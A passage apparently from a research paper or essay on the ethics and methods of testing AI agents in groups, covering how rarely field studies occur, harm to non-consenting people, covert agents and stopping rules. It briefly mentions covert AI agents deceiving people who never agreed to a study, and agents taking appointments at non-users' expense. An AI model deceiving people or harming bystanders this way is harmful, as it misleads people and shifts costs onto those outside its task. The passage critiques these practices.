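The remaining 18 papers were literature reviews or used several methods. At most one in 22 papers was a field study, and 82 of the 112 named no place where the system would operate. Papers that named a place were not significantly more likely to report a real-world test, and neither were papers about newer agents built on language models.

The counts are uncertain. Two language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and a person checked 50 of them. The person agreed with the better model on the type of evaluation about 74 per cent of the time, though many of the 50 were chosen because they were difficult. A paper may also describe a field test that its abstract doesn't mention. Even if there were twice as many field studies as counted, simulations would outnumber them three to one. Some field studies might also record only whether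 users liked the system, without measuring spillovers.

### People who have not agreed to take part

Experiments on groups can harm people who haven't consented, an ethical problem that experiments on individuals largely avoid. In the appointment trial, the clinic could ask the 100 users for consent. The other 100 people would lose half their chance of an appointment, but the clinic might not think to ask them because they receive nothing. An experiment designed to measure spillovers creates these effects on others deliberately.

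Individual consent is often impractical. If a team's shared assistant reads every message, one member can't opt out without stopping the trial for everyone. Someone who withdraws can have her own data deleted, but her colleagues still have their agents. Even mapping ties involves people who have not agreed, because a participant who lists her collaborators gives researchers information about them.

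Using covert agents also involves deceiving participants. Gaubert and colleagues obtained their participants' consent but, to avoid biasing them, did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the statements they saw. This is much easier to defend than the Reddit experiment, whose subjects had never agreed to any study. Participants can accept in advance that some information will be withheld, and researchers can reveal it afterwards. The warning in the design above works in the same way, but it prevents the experiment from measuring how people behave when it has never occurred to them that an agent might be present.

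The main argument for experimenting despite these problems is that organisations introduce agents anyway. Without a trial, the agents affect the same people in the same ways, but nobody measures the effects or has agreed when to stop. If a hospital has already decided to introduce agents on all its wards, randomising the order adds little risk and could reveal harm early. The argument is much weaker when researchers expose people to agents they would not otherwise have encountered, as on Reddit. Organisations can also abuse the argument, because they can always claim that they would have deployed the system anyway.

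Researchers can reduce the burden on people outside the study. They can start with simulations or volunteers, test on appointments that are easy to replace, and reserve some appointments for people without agents. They can tell everyone in the affected group about the trial, including non-users, and give them someone to complain to. Representatives of the group can help decide whether the trial should take place, but their approval does not replace the consent of those who stand to lose most.

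The rule for stopping a trial should also depend on what happens to non-users. At the clinic, a safety committee that looked only at users would see a success rate of 75 per cent and let the trial continue. If it also looked at non-users, it would see that their success rate had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, and might end the trial within a week.
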